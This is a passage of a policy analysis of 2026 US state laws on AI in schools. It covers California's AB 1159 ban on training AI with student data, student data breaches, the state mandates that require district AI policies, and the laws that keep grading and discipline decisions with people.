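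Rules that a state sets for its own schools are the safest from federal preemption. A state that requires districts to adopt an AI policy, or bars them from letting software decide suspensions, is managing its own public services. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress preempts state law by regulating private parties and cannot give orders to state legislatures. The House draft would probably not reach these rules either, because a rule about who grades an essay does not target model development. The order's exception for a state's use of AI probably covers these rules too, although it refers to "State government" and does not mention local school districts.

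A state is almost as secure when it sets terms for the software its districts buy. A company that dislikes the terms can decline the sale, and courts generally give a state more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. The order's exception also explicitly covers procurement. A state would be less secure if it bought only from companies that changed the products they sell to other customers.

Laws that put duties directly on companies are more exposed to federal preemption. Under the House draft, a company could argue that California's AB 1159, which bans training AI on student data, targets the development of AI models. California could answer that the bill protects student records, regardless of how a company wants to use them. It might also call the bill a child safety measure, but the order does not define that term, and it may not cover privacy. The FTC's theory is less of a threat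 to the bill, because a limit on training data does not force a model to give false answers.

Without a new federal statute, a challenger would probably turn to the Constitution's commerce clause, which courts read as a limit on state laws that burden trade between states. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has promoted this argument against state AI laws. It relies on *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a 1970 Supreme Court decision that lets courts strike down a law if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" relative to its local benefits. Bullock expects the argument to fail against the best-known state AI laws. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the court generally required purposeful discrimination against out-of-state businesses, and Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that such policy choices "usually belong to the people and their elected representatives." A student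 privacy law that treats in-state and out-of-state companies alike does not discriminate in that way.

A threat to withhold funding can be effective against any of these laws, even one that would easily survive in court. States have some legal defense against such threats. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the Transportation Department could not make its grants depend on help with immigration enforcement, partly because Congress had not authorized the condition. States would find it harder to challenge funding conditions in the broadband program, since its statute lets judges overturn many of NTIA's decisions only for corruption, fraud or misconduct.

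Discretionary grants make up more than a quarter of the roughly $1 trillion a year that the federal government gives state and local governments, and they include the education grants that McMahon can attach the AI priority to. In principle, a district could earn extra points for an AI project and then lose the grant because of its state's AI law, though the priority itself contains no such condition.

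## Student data privacy and the ban on training AI with student records

California's AB 1159, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, bars education technology companies from training AI on data that identifies a student. It also limits how long they may keep student data, extends the state's protections to college students, and lets students sue. The law was enacted nine months after President Trump's order against state AI laws, and it is of the kind most exposed to a federal challenge.

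### How a student's essay can end up in a model

When a district buys an AI writing tutor, it typically first sends the company a class list, often automatically, from its student information system, the database that holds enrollment, grades and contact details. Students then log in with their school accounts, and the company's servers store what they type, the tutor's replies, and technical data such as which device each student uses. FERPA usually lets the district share all this without asking parents.

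Many tutoring companies use another company's language model. When a student asks for feedback on an essay, the tutoring company sends it with some instructions to a provider such as OpenAI or Google, whose model writes the comments. The provider may keep a copy for a while, for instance to detect abuse. The essay can therefore be stored in the tutoring company's database, its backups and the provider's logs.

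Generating feedback on an essay does not train the model, because the model's parameters, the billions of numbers its output depends on, stay the same. Training is a separate step in which the company gathers stored essays, perhaps with teachers' grades, and runs software that has the model predict each next piece of text and adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. Student work is valuable for this because it shows which mistakes students make and which explanations help.

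A company can delete a student's essay from a database by removing an entry, but a model trained on the essay has no such entry. Training on the essay slightly changed many of the model's parameters, which also reflect all the other training text. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the essay, which may be cheap for a small model and very expensive for a large one. Researchers are working on ways to remove a text's influence from a finished model, but it is hard to verify that none remains. Models never reproduce most of their training text word for word, though researchers have prompted language models into reproducing names and phone numbers.

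Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a California nonprofit, sponsored the bill. In its statement on the signing, *Governor signs PRC-Sponsored AB 1159 into law, strengthening privacy protections for students* (2026), it argues that training a model on student information is irreversible. That is a little too strong, because a regulator can order a company to delete the model. In a 2023 case, the FTC required Edmodo, a classroom platform, to delete any models it had built with data collected from children without valid consent. But a regulator can order deletion only if it learns of the training.

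### The PowerSchool and Canvas breaches

The largest known harms to student privacy have little to do with AI. In December 2024 a hacker used a stolen password to get into a support portal at PowerSchool, which runs student information systems for thousands of districts. Federal prosecutors said the hacker took data on more than 60 million students and about 10 million teachers. The data included Social Security numbers or medical details for some of them. PowerSchool paid a ransom, but extortionists still used the data to threaten several districts in May 2025.

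In 2026 thieves breached Canvas, a platform where teachers post assignments and students hand them in. According to *Privacy for every student*, a Privacy Rights Clearinghouse campaign page for AB 1159, the breach exposed hundreds of millions of records at thousands of institutions, including California's public universities. One student can have many records, so this figure can't be compared with PowerSchool's count of people.

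Both were thefts of stored records, which can happen with any school software, so a ban on AI training would not have prevented them. A limit on how long companies keep data would have helped more, since in some districts the stolen PowerSchool data included students who had left years earlier.

AI adds some risks of its own. An AI product can reproduce its training data or send outside companies more information than a task requires. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026) cites the Los Angeles school district's contract with AllHere, a startup that built a chatbot for the district and misused student data. A former employee alleged that the chatbot put students' personal details into prompts even when the question did not call for them.

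Supporters of AB 1159 cited a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology in which nearly 30% of LGBTQ+ students said that online monitoring had outed them or someone they knew. The share who were themselves outed may be much lower, since the figure includes students who only knew someone who was. Such harms are harder to classify because, although AI lets schools scan far more messages than staff could read, a simple keyword filter can also send an alert that leads a school to call a student's parents.

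### What the new COPPA rule adds

In January 2025, the FTC amended its rule under COPPA, the federal law on children's online privacy, and gave companies until April 22, 2026, to comply with most of the changes. A company now needs separate parental consent to disclose a child's data to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC said that disclosing data to train AI is not integral, so it requires separate consent. Companies must also have a written retention policy and may not keep children's data indefinitely. The rule now treats biometric identifiers, such as voiceprints, as personal information.

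The FTC had also proposed to specify in the rule when a school may consent in a parent's place, but dropped the idea because the Education Department was planning to revise its FERPA regulations. Schools therefore still depend on FTC guidance, which allows such consent only for educational uses. Training a commercial model probably falls outside that limit, though the rule does not settle the question.

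### California's 2014 law and its gaps

California already regulated education technology companies directly under SB 1177, which the legislature passed unanimously in 2014. The law, now called the K-12 Pupil Online Personal Information Protection Act (KOPIPA), took effect in 2016. It applies to operators, which are companies that run online services for school purposes, and protects covered information, which is data that identifies a student. Operators may not sell this information, use it to target advertising, or build a profile of a student except for school purposes. A second law extended similar rules to preschools. In a letter to the bill's author, Assemblymember Dawn Addis, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (2025) wrote that more than twenty states had followed California's example.

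The 2014 law had four main gaps. It covered a product only if the company knew that people used it "primarily" for school purposes and had designed and marketed it for those purposes. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (2026) argues that this left doubt about which businesses had to comply. The law also did not protect college students. As a California Legislature staff analysis notes, it did not expressly address AI and relied entirely on the attorney general for enforcement.

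The College Board, the nonprofit behind the SAT, became the main example of the doubt about scope. *AB 1159* (2026), a staff analysis of the bill for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites a 2020 Consumer Reports investigation that found the College Board sent details of students' activity on its website to at least seven technology companies that profit from advertising. Addis tried in 2024 to bring testing organizations under the 2014 law, but industry opposition reduced that bill to a separate, narrower chapter.

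### Which companies AB 1159 covers

AB 1159 broadens the definition of "operator" by removing the word "primarily" and changing "designed and marketed" to "designed or marketed." Under the bill, a company is an operator if it knows that schools use its product for school purposes and it either designed or marketed the product for those purposes. The definition also includes companies working on an operator's behalf and providers of digital textbooks, but excludes schools, districts and the state education department. The bill also amends the definition of covered information to expressly include demographics, extracurricular activities, behavioral information and device identifiers.

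The College Board objected that dropping "primarily" would bring in products made for the general public. The committee's staff replied that the law still exempts general-audience products not designed or marketed for schools. This answers the objection, but the exemption leaves out much of students' AI use, since most teenagers who use AI for schoolwork use general tools such as ChatGPT. AB 1159 would probably cover a version of a chatbot marketed to schools, but probably not a personal account that a student uses at home, even if the student pastes in the same essay.

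### How the training ban changed

Addis first filed AB 1159 in February 2025 as a placeholder with no substantive changes to the law, and added the training ban that March. CalMatters' *AB 1159* (2026), a page in the news organization's database of California bills, includes the final text and the successive drafts, three of which show how the ban developed.

| Draft | Training AI on student data | Deidentified data | Notice before a lawsuit |
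|---|---|---|---|
| March 24, 2025 | Banned unless it serves a school purpose and benefits the school | Allowed for some uses, but not defined | 45 days |
| January 5, 2026 | Banned for covered information, with no exception for school purposes | Defined, with three conditions | 45 days |
| August 21, 2026 (final wording) | Same ban | School may review the company's method before use | 60 days |

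The March 2025 exception was broad enough that a tutoring company could have argued that training its model on student essays improved the tutor and so benefited the school. The January draft removed the exception but narrowed the ban from "information" to "covered information." Under that draft, a company can no longer justify training by its educational purpose and has to show that the data does not identify anyone.

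The final text of AB 1159 bars an operator from knowingly using covered information to train a generative AI system or to develop any AI system. California law defines training to include testing, validating and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples). The ban does not stop a company from using AI to respond to a student. The bill expressly preserves the use of student data for "adaptive learning," such as choosing the next math problem based on a student's last answer.

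Data counts as deidentified only if nobody can reasonably link it to a particular student, school or household. The company must take reasonable measures to keep it that way, publicly promise not to reidentify it, and bind anyone who receives it to the same terms. The company must also follow FERPA's standards and any school policy, and let the school review its deidentification method before using the data. If the school reviews the method, the company can't use the data until the school is satisfied.

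However, the school doesn't have to review anything. In June, the Senate Committee on Education's analysis of *AB 1159* (2026) pointed out that federal guidance expects schools to take an active part in judging whether data is safely deidentified, while the bill left that judgment to companies. The August amendments gave schools a veto but no money or staff to use it. Many districts already lack the capacity to negotiate privacy terms, according to the Federation of American Scientists memo, so in most of them the company will probably decide for itself whether the data is safely deidentified.

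A clause that California kept from the 2014 law creates a larger uncertainty. Under that clause, the list of prohibited acts, which now includes AI training, does not stop an operator from using information for "maintaining, developing, supporting, improving, or diagnosing" its own service. The operator of an AI tutor could argue that training the tutor on students' essays counts as improving it.

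A court would probably reject that argument. Courts usually let a specific ban prevail over a general permission, and legislators deliberately removed an exception narrower than the one the company would claim. Still, the literal wording would support the company. It could also cite Senate staff analyses, which California courts sometimes consult when a statute is unclear and which continued to describe the deleted exception for school purposes until late August. Legislators could have prevented the dispute by stating that the clause does not apply to AI training.

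AB 1159 also does not address models that companies trained before the ban, so it does not clearly require a company that lawfully trained a model on student essays in 2025 to retrain or withdraw it.

### Sensitive data, retention and college students

Operators may not knowingly collect, use, keep or disclose covered information about a student's reproductive or sexual health, immigration status, sexual orientation or gender identity. The March 2025 draft allowed this when necessary for a school purpose, but the January draft removed that exception too. The sponsor worried that thieves could steal such information or the government could subpoena it. The sponsor also cited courseware for a required college health course that asked students how many sexual partners they had had.

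A flat ban is easier to enforce than a test of necessity, but it may prohibit useful products. Questions about contraception could be justified in a health course, and companies often run the databases where schools record a student's gender. The final text contains no guidance on how schools and their suppliers should handle such cases.

Under AB 1159, a company may keep covered information only as long as it reasonably needs it for the original purpose of collection, and must then delete it. The company needs a written retention policy with a timetable, and may not keep a record longer than the school keeps the same record. Official student files are exempt. Under the 2014 law, as later amended, a company had to delete data when the school asked, or when a family asked at least 60 days after the student had left. AB 1159 requires deletion even if nobody asks, which should reduce what a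 breach like PowerSchool's can expose.

The changes for preschools and K-12 schools take effect on January 1, 2027, under California's usual timetable for new laws. The rules for colleges follow on July 1, 2027. College students get largely the same protections, and companies also may not collect their precise location. Sponsor documents give two figures for the number of college students the rules will protect, 2.5 million and 2.9 million. *Tech companies are selling kids’ data* (Echelman, 2026) names Canvas and the language-learning company Duolingo among the providers that face stricter rules.

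Associations of college stores objected that FERPA and California's general consumer privacy law already addressed much of this. But FERPA imposes its duties on colleges, and the consumer law applies mainly to large for-profit businesses, so it doesn't cover nonprofits such as the College Board. The stores did win a concession that allows companies to keep contacting students about course materials, payments, rentals and returns.

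### The right to sue

Until now only the attorney general could enforce these laws. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, which advocates for the bill, counts a single public enforcement action in nearly ten years. That count leaves out any warnings the attorney general sent privately. It is also weak evidence that most companies obeyed, because a regulator can rarely see how a company uses data inside its own systems.

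AB 1159 gives students a private right of action, so they or their parents can sue a company directly. A student who has suffered actual damages can recover the greater of those damages or $500 per violation, plus attorney's fees and possibly punitive damages. The student can also ask the court to order the company to stop the violations, and can sue on behalf of others in the same position. If a company's poor security harmed 100,000 students, minimum damages would be $50 million.

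Before suing, a student must send the company written notice by certified or registered mail, describing the violation and demanding a remedy, and then wait 60 days. If the company corrects the problem within that time, or agrees to correct it within a reasonable time, the student cannot proceed with an individual lawsuit. To stop a class action, the company must also make a reasonable effort to find the other affected students, offer them the same remedy, and end the violation. A student who sues must send the attorney general a copy of the complaint within 10 days.

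These steps work well when a company has kept a file too long, because it can delete the file, but they work poorly for AI training. A company can promise to stop training on student essays, but it can undo past training only by retraining or deleting the model, and AB 1159 does not define an "appropriate correction." Proving actual damages may be even harder. If a model was trained on an essay but never reproduced it, the student may have lost privacy without any harm a court can measure. The new right to sue is therefore likely to matter more for data breaches and improper disclosures than for violations of the training ban.

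### The case for the ban and the industry's objections

The sponsor sees training AI on student work as another way to make money from information that students gave for their education, much like the advertising and data sales that California banned in 2014. Students usually can't refuse, because the school or professor chooses the software. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse also told the Assembly committee that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google already promise not to train on data from their education products. A law would require every company to do the same, and districts wouldn't have to negotiate it in each contract.

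TechNet, a technology industry association, and the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill would slow the development of better classroom tools, lead to costly lawsuits "without clear guardrails," and hinder students who want to share their data, for instance to apply for scholarships.

The August amendments largely met the objection about scholarships by letting testing organizations send or sell student data to scholarship programs under contracts that restrict further use. The complaint about lawsuits was overstated, because a student must show actual damages and the company gets time to correct the problem. Legislators extended that time from 30 days to 60 after the industry's June letter.

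The objection that the ban would hinder innovation deserves more weight. The committee's staff replied that companies can still train on deidentified data. That is a good reply for multiple-choice answers, but essays are much harder to deidentify because the story can identify a student even without a name, and voice recordings are harder still. Reading software that listens to children must recognize young voices and many accents, and recordings of real students are an obvious way to improve it. Developers can pay volunteers for recordings, but they will get fewer of them, and the software may work less well for children whose speech differs most from the volunteers'.

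The voluntary promises that the sponsor cites weaken the industry's case, since the largest AI companies evidently sell education products without training on student data. But the promises also suggest that the practice may be less common than the campaign implied, which slightly weakens the sponsor's case. The examples in the committee's analysis concern advertising, data sharing and intrusive questions, and none is a documented case of a school product training AI on student work. The ban is mainly a precaution, which is defensible because a mistake is so hard to reverse and because the ban requires little change from companies that already keep student data out of training.

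The Senate passed the bill 32 to 0 on August 30, and the Assembly approved the final version 70 to 4 the next day. Echelman points out that unions representing teachers, nurses and college professors, all large political donors, supported the bill.

### One essay under the old law and the new

In a hypothetical example, Ana, a 15-year-old in Fresno, uses an AI writing tutor in her English class. She types in an essay about arriving from Honduras at nine and worrying about her immigration status. The company also sells the tutor to adults who want help with job applications, and most of its customers are adults.

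Under the 2014 law, the company could argue that it was not an operator, because people did not use its product "primarily" for school. If the law did apply, the company could not sell the essay or use it to target advertising. It could send the essay to an outside model provider only under a contract that barred the provider from using it for anything else. This kept the provider from training on Ana's essay, but the law did not expressly bar the tutoring company from training its own model on it. The company could keep the essay until the district asked for it to be deleted, or until Ana had left and her family asked. Only the attorney general could enforce the law.

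From January 2027 the company is clearly an operator, because it markets the tutor to schools and knows that they use it. It can still use AI to comment on Ana's essay, but it cannot train a model on the essay as she wrote it unless a court accepts the argument about improving its service. Deleting her name would not be enough, since her school, country of origin and year of arrival could identify her. The company would have to remove so much that it would probably be better off leaving the essay out of its training data. Once the essay has served its purpose, perhaps at the end of the course, the company must delete it unless it is part of Ana's official school record.

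Ana's mention of her immigration status is a harder problem, because the law bars the company from knowingly collecting such information and has no exception for a student who volunteers it. If the company never asked and no employee read the essay, it can argue that it did not collect the information knowingly. But its software processed the passage and commented on it, and it is unclear whether that counts as knowledge. A cautious company might scan essays for sensitive subjects and block any that contain them, but that would increase monitoring of students, and Ana would lose help with the essay that may matter most to her.

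### Vermont's registration bill

A Vermont bill, H 650, would require education technology providers to register with the state every year and certify that they comply with privacy rules. California has no such register and relies on the attorney general, and now on students, to act against companies that break its rules.

A register would be most useful to small districts, where a school with one technology employee could check whether a company had registered instead of reading its whole privacy policy. The state would also know which companies to contact after a breach. But a company's own certificate is only as reliable as the checks behind it, because a company that misunderstands the rules or means to break them can still certify that it follows them. Registration also costs a small company about as much in Vermont as it would in California, for a much smaller market, so some might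 stop selling in Vermont.

H 650 had not become law when MultiState reviewed the year's bills in March 2026. Unless legislators passed it before they adjourned, its supporters will have to file it again in 2027.

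## Laws that require school districts to adopt AI policies

In 2026 Idaho, Maryland and Virginia enacted laws that require every school district to adopt an AI policy that fits a framework or guidance written by the state education department. Oklahoma's SB 1734 also requires every district to adopt a written policy, before the 2027–28 school year. By late July, four states had enacted laws requiring their education departments to develop AI frameworks for districts, according to Ballotpedia's *Hall Pass* (2026), a newsletter on school board politics.

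Earlier laws often required only state guidance, as in Illinois, or only local policies, as in Tennessee. The newer laws require both, so a district has state guidance to start from and cannot ignore it. Most of the newer laws also set a deadline.

### Ohio's deadline of July 1, 2026

Ohio took this approach a year earlier in its 2025 budget law, HB 96, which gave the state education department until December 31, 2025, to write a model policy and districts until July 1, 2026, to adopt their own. STEM schools and community schools (Ohio's term for charter schools) must also adopt policies. The section of the law that appears in the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *AI Model Policy for Ohio Districts and Schools* requires only that the model policy address appropriate use by students and staff for educational purposes.

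Districts had about six months to write a policy based on the state's model. They could also adopt the model unchanged, according to *Policy Guidance* (2025) from AIOHIOED, a website on AI for Ohio schools. *K-12 AI Policy Compared* (Kessler, 2026), an article for the research group Agora Education Services, points out that the law requires districts to have a policy but leaves nearly all of the policy's content to local boards.

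Ohio does not appear to have published a count of the districts that met the deadline. Even a high count would prove little, because a board could comply just by voting to adopt the model policy. It would be more useful to find out whether Ohio's teachers know what their districts allow. According to Ballotpedia, more than half of teachers nationwide said in the NPR/Ipsos poll, taken shortly before the deadline, that their district had offered no guidance on using AI or that they weren't sure what the guidance was. If Ohio's teachers gave much the same answers in 2027, the mandate would have had little effect beyond the written policies.

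### Idaho's SB 1227

The Idaho House passed the state's bill 62 to 6, the Senate approved the final version 27 to 6, and Governor Brad Little signed it on March 19, according to the Idaho Legislature's *S1227aaH*, the bill's official history. The Idaho Department of Education writes the framework and the State Board of Education approves it. Each district and charter school then adopts a policy for students and employees that applies in school buildings, during school activities and on school-issued devices. The Idaho Legislature's *Policy adoption* (2026), the section of the state code on local policies, requires each policy to align with the framework, define appropriate and prohibited uses of generative AI, and include safeguards for privacy, data security, accessibility and academic integrity.

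That section contains no deadline or penalty. The law took effect on July 1, when districts still had no framework to align with. Boise State Public Radio's *Idaho State Board of Education adopts new AI guidelines* (2026) reports that the state board unanimously approved one on August 12. Idaho EdNews' *State board roundup* (2026) adds that the framework still needs the Legislature's approval and, if approved next session, will take effect before the 2027–28 school year. The section on local policies mentions only the board's approval, so it is unclear whether districts have to act sooner, and a school board could reasonably justify waiting until 2027.

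The law came with no new state money, and its sponsors wrote in the Idaho Legislature's *Statement of Purpose* that it needed none from the state's general fund. State superintendent Debbie Critchfield said in Idaho EdNews' *'Constant battle'* that the new guidance would include industry partnerships and grants to pay for AI subscriptions, because many teachers use free chatbots without realizing that these collect what they type. The subscriptions could fix that privacy problem, but districts that depend on industry partners may end up with whatever products those partners sell.

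After parents complained that legislators were forcing AI on teachers, Critchfield also explained that the law does not require schools to use it. The framework doesn't require AI in any subject or grade either, and a district could comply with a policy that prohibits most uses.

### Maryland's SB 720

Maryland requires more of its districts. The Maryland General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Ready Schools Act* (2026) directs the state education department to publish separate guidance for students, educators, administrators and parents, and to review it every year. Each of the state's 24 school systems must have a policy aligned with the guidance within 120 days of its release. Each must also appoint an AI coordinator from its central office's noninstructional staff. School systems must choose AI tools using a scoring rubric that the department writes. They must also follow the state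 technology department's rules on buying AI, which previously applied to state agencies but not to schools.

Legislators settled on the rubric after dropping two plans that would have given the state more of the work. The Maryland General Assembly's *Senate Bill 906*, which failed in 2025, would have required the education department to keep a list of approved AI tools and update it annually. SB 720 as filed would have had Morgan State University or another university help certify that tools met the state's guidelines. The Senate replaced this with the rubric, which a university may help a school system apply on request. Maryland's school systems must judge the tools themselves, although FutureEd's June summary of the law still mentions certification.

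The state budget included $500,000 for the state department. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026) on HB 1057, the companion bill, estimated that the state department would spend $610,100 in the first year, mostly on three new employees, and between about $420,000 and $480,000 a year after that. The analysts wrote that the department lacked the capacity, experience and expertise to do the work with its existing staff. They also expected school systems to spend more, "potentially significantly," but the bill provided no money for them.

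Governor Wes Moore signed SB 720 on May 26, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Ready Schools Act* (2026). The Maryland General Assembly records that HB 1057 passed the House 124 to 11 on April 13 and then went to the Senate's rules committee. HB 1057 was no longer needed because SB 720 had cleared both chambers the same day.

In *Maryland school districts face fall deadline to set AI policies*, Nachman (2026) reports that the department presented its guidelines to the State Board of Education in February but held them back to make sure they fit the law. If the department released them on June 1, when the law took effect, the 120 days ended on September 29. The Maryland Association of Counties also expected that most school systems would have to comply in September (Conduit Street, *Deadline for AI Policies in Local Schools Approaches in Maryland*, 2026).

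Frederick County's director of curriculum told Nachman that the district's policy already met the guidelines, though it planned to set up an advisory group on AI. Washington County's board gave initial approval to a policy that staff had based on a state model, LocalNews1 reported.

Anne Arundel County probably missed the deadline, though it may have had older rules that satisfied the law. Calefati (2026) reported on October 23 that the school board was still discussing a draft while parents and teachers pressed it to restrict AI (*Anne Arundel parents, teachers urge school board to restrict AI*). One parent asked, "Why are we rushing to embrace AI blindly?" In mid-November the superintendent, Mark Bedell, was still holding community meetings and had promised to listen to families before recommending a policy (Calefati, 2026, *Ban it or embrace it?*). SB 720 sets no penalty for being late.

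The delay isn't necessarily a failure. Bedell was involving parents, who had almost no part in writing the state guidance documents around the country, and a 120-day period that falls mostly in the summer leaves little time for that. The state was slow too. SB 720 created a collaborative of officials, educators, parents and students, which must recommend by January 1, 2027, how the state should keep its academic standards up to date on AI. On September 10, Conduit Street wrote that the collaborative did not appear to have met.

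### Virginia's HB 1186 and SB 394

Virginia combined its mandate with trials. According to Ortiz, HB 1186 and its companion, SB 394, require the state education department to compile information on AI use and post guidance on using it equitably. Local school boards must adopt policies consistent with that guidance. The guidance must also cover teacher training, according to ExcelinEd's *State K-12 AI Policy in 2026* (2026), a review by an education policy group that promotes its own model law on AI products for schools.

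The legislation also creates the AI Innovation in Education Pilot Program, which FutureEd describes as a way to fund, evaluate and expand new uses of AI in schools. The Idaho and Maryland laws fund no such trials. If the evaluations are good, Virginia's department could use results from the state's own classrooms to revise its guidance. But the pilot money does not help a board that has no one to write its policy. Neither Ortiz nor FutureEd mentions a deadline for boards or a penalty for those that do nothing.

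A board that adopts no policy is breaking the law even if there is no penalty. In principle, a parent could ask a court to order the board to adopt one. But a lawsuit would cost far more than writing a policy, and the court probably wouldn't require the policy to be good. In practice, these laws depend on school boards wanting to obey them and on state officials noticing when they don't.

### Proposals in West Virginia and Utah

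A West Virginia bill, HB 5205, would have required the State Board of Education to write model AI policies, which would have applied automatically to any district that had not adopted a compliant policy by July 2027, FutureEd reports. The bill would also have made some funding depend on compliance.

A default like this would cover every student on the deadline even if half of the boards never voted. A small district could decide that the state's text was good enough and spend its time training teachers. But a board might never read the policy that governs its schools, and teachers might not hear of it. Mistakes in the model policy would also do more harm, because they would take effect in every district that fails to act.

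Utah's SB 322 would have created a five-year regulatory sandbox in which schools could test AI products under a regulator's supervision. Districts could have volunteered for pilot programs with strict rules on privacy, safety and human oversight. Expanding a program statewide would have required an independent evaluation and the legislature's approval.

A sandbox would have suited the limited evidence on AI in schools. Kessler cites a 2026 review by Stanford's SCALE Initiative, which examined more than 800 papers on AI in K-12 education and found only 20 with strong causal evidence, none of which examined students' use of AI in American K-12 classrooms. A newer two-year trial of the Khanmigo tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools found small gains in math, though most students used the tutor infrequently. A sandbox could have added studies like this one. But AI changes a lot in five years,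 so an evaluation might describe a product that no longer existed in that form.

Neither HB 5205 nor SB 322 appears to have become law. Both legislatures adjourned in March, and FutureEd still described the bills as proposals in June.

### New Mexico's compulsory reading test

New Mexico has no statute on AI in schools, and its education department's guidance is optional. But since the start of the 2025–26 school year, the department has required all students in kindergarten through second grade to take a reading test that uses AI.

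In the test, Amira ISIP, a child reads aloud to a computer, and the software recognizes the words, detects errors, measures fluency and gives immediate feedback. According to Ortiz, students take it at the beginning, middle and end of the year, and those who are not yet proficient must also take it every month. Struggling readers therefore spend the most time with the software. The test is optional in third grade.

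A test like this can save a teacher the hours of teaching lost to listening to 25 children one at a time, and frequent checks can catch a reading problem early. The test is available in English and Spanish, and the department has approved it for dyslexia screening in both languages. Ortiz's brief, which draws on the department's information, reports 96% agreement with human raters. That figure is hard to interpret without more detail. If it refers to single words, and children read most words correctly, software that marked every word correct would also agree with human raters most of the time. The important measures are how often the software catches real errors and whether it does so equally well for children with different accents.

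Ortiz could not find out how the department had vetted Amira or whom it had consulted, and legislators and families raised similar questions at a hearing in April 2026. The state has no standards for buying AI tools, no formal process for evaluating them and no student privacy requirements specific to AI. The company keeps the children's voice recordings in deidentified form for the length of the state contract, although a district or charter school can ask it to delete them.

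A law like Idaho's would not have prevented this, because laws that require local policies govern what districts do and don't oblige the state department to vet the products it chooses for every district. Idaho's state reading test also has students read aloud to Amira, and Idaho EdNews notes that this may be an exception to Critchfield's assurance that schools can choose not to use AI. Thirteen other states have contracts with Amira's company, so the same gap may exist elsewhere.

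Ortiz suggests that New Mexico's legislators consider requiring districts to adopt AI policies by a set date or having the department maintain a model policy. Ortiz's suggestions on privacy and procurement standards would do more to address Amira if the standards also applied to the department. Legislators can consider these suggestions in the 60-day session of 2027.

### Who checks the software

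ExcelinEd objects that the new policies leave districts to do most of the evaluation of AI tools, and that many districts lack the staff for it. It is right that districts do most of this work. Kessler compared Florida, California, Ohio and Maryland in November and found that districts vet AI tools in all four, and that none of the states has a list of approved products.

The Idaho Department of Education's *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Education Framework* (2026), for example, advises districts vetting an AI tool to ask how the company uses, shares and deletes data, who can see the data, and whether the company uses it for training. It also advises them to ask whether the tool complies with six federal laws as well as state privacy and AI laws, and to always sign a data privacy agreement with the company after choosing a tool. These are the right questions, but a district without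 a lawyer and a security specialist to judge the answers will often have to take the company's word.

In practice, whoever is willing can end up doing the job. In Notus, a small Idaho town, colleagues turned to social studies teacher Jess Miller for help with technology. Miller told Idaho EdNews about leading the effort to get several teachers accounts on Eduaide, an AI lesson planner, and arranging a training session, but was unsure how lasting the effect had been.

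Even large districts expect to need more staff. Anne Arundel, Frederick and St. Mary's counties told Maryland's legislative analysts that they would have to pay for AI specialists, and Montgomery County expected to hire a coordinator and involve several departments in writing its policy. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services put salaries and benefits for the state's three new positions at $430,618, or about $144,000 each. If all 24 school systems hired one person at that cost, they would spend about $3.4 million, more than five times the state's own cost. Some will give the work to an existing employee, as Baltimore City may. Maryland's systems mostly cover whole counties and are far larger than the average American district, so they can add staff more easily than a rural district with a few hundred students, which can't hire an AI specialist.

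There is little broader evidence on readiness. Maryland's failed 2025 bill would have required a statewide assessment of how well school systems could handle AI and what support they needed, according to the Maryland General Assembly. Under SB 720, the new collaborative is to study how each system uses AI, but its first report isn't due until December 2027, more than a year after the policies are due.

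Supporters of local control reply that districts differ too much for one set of rules. Mary Pat Fannon, who heads the association of Maryland's school superintendents, told Nachman that districts wanted the flexibility to work with their own unions, principals and communities. Idaho's sponsors described their framework as a guide that would not replace local decisions. This is a good argument about teaching, because a district where most students have laptops at home may reasonably want different homework rules from one where they don't, and teachers are more likely to follow a policy they helped write. Not all teachers want flexibility, though. Justin Fauntroy, who teaches technology at a Montgomery County middle school, wanted the district to set out exactly how students may use AI and what happens if they misuse it.

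The argument is much weaker for software. A tutoring program that keeps recordings or sends essays to another company usually does so in every district that buys it. If a hundred districts each investigate the same product, they mostly repeat one another's work, and those with the least expertise are the most likely to miss a problem. A state could check privacy and security once and leave each district to decide whether the product suits its classrooms. Richard Kincaid, an assistant state superintendent in Maryland, described a partial version of this to Nachman, in which monitoring for privacy and bias is not negotiable but school systems have more freedom to choose tools.

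Local control also produces less variety than its supporters suggest. One Idaho district's *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, adopted in September 2025, comes from a model policy manual, and the Bruneau-Grand View Joint School District's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* opens with the same text. Copying is sensible for a small district, which may still apply the policy in its own way. But a district that copies its policy already relies on someone else's judgment and would probably welcome the same help with software.

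A state's list of approved AI products will soon be out of date if officials update it only once a year, because a company can change a product the week after the state approves it. State vetting could also favor large companies that can afford a long review. A state education department may be no better qualified than a district to vet products, as Maryland's analysts found of their own department, but a state can at least hire a few specialists and spread the cost over every district.

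ExcelinEd proposes help that doesn't include an official list of approved tools, such as standard evaluation criteria and contract language that districts can copy. Alabama has published a model procurement policy that includes a clause restricting how companies use data. A small district that insists on a clause used across the state has more bargaining power than one that writes its own. Idaho's education department could maintain a list of approved tools without a new law, because SB 1227 already allows it.

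## Laws that keep grading, discipline and teaching decisions with people

Software that passes a district's checks can still make mistakes, so some of the 2026 bills deal with who makes the final decision about a student or a teacher. Oklahoma, Illinois and California enacted such laws, while bills in Washington and Arizona stalled. Each measure uses a different legal test.

| Bill | Key words | What it governs | Status in early December 2026 |
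|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma SB 1734 | AI may not be the "primary basis" | Grades, discipline and other high-stakes decisions about students | In force since July 1, 2026 |
| Washington SB 5956 | Software may not be the "sole or determinative basis" | Student discipline | Passed the Senate but not the House |
| Illinois SB 2909 | AI may not "assign" a score or rating | Teacher evaluations | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
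| California AB 2148 | "natural person" | Who counts as a school employee or contractor | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Arizona HB 4040 | "natural person" reviews flagged work | Students' unauthorized use of AI | No recorded progress after February 2026 |

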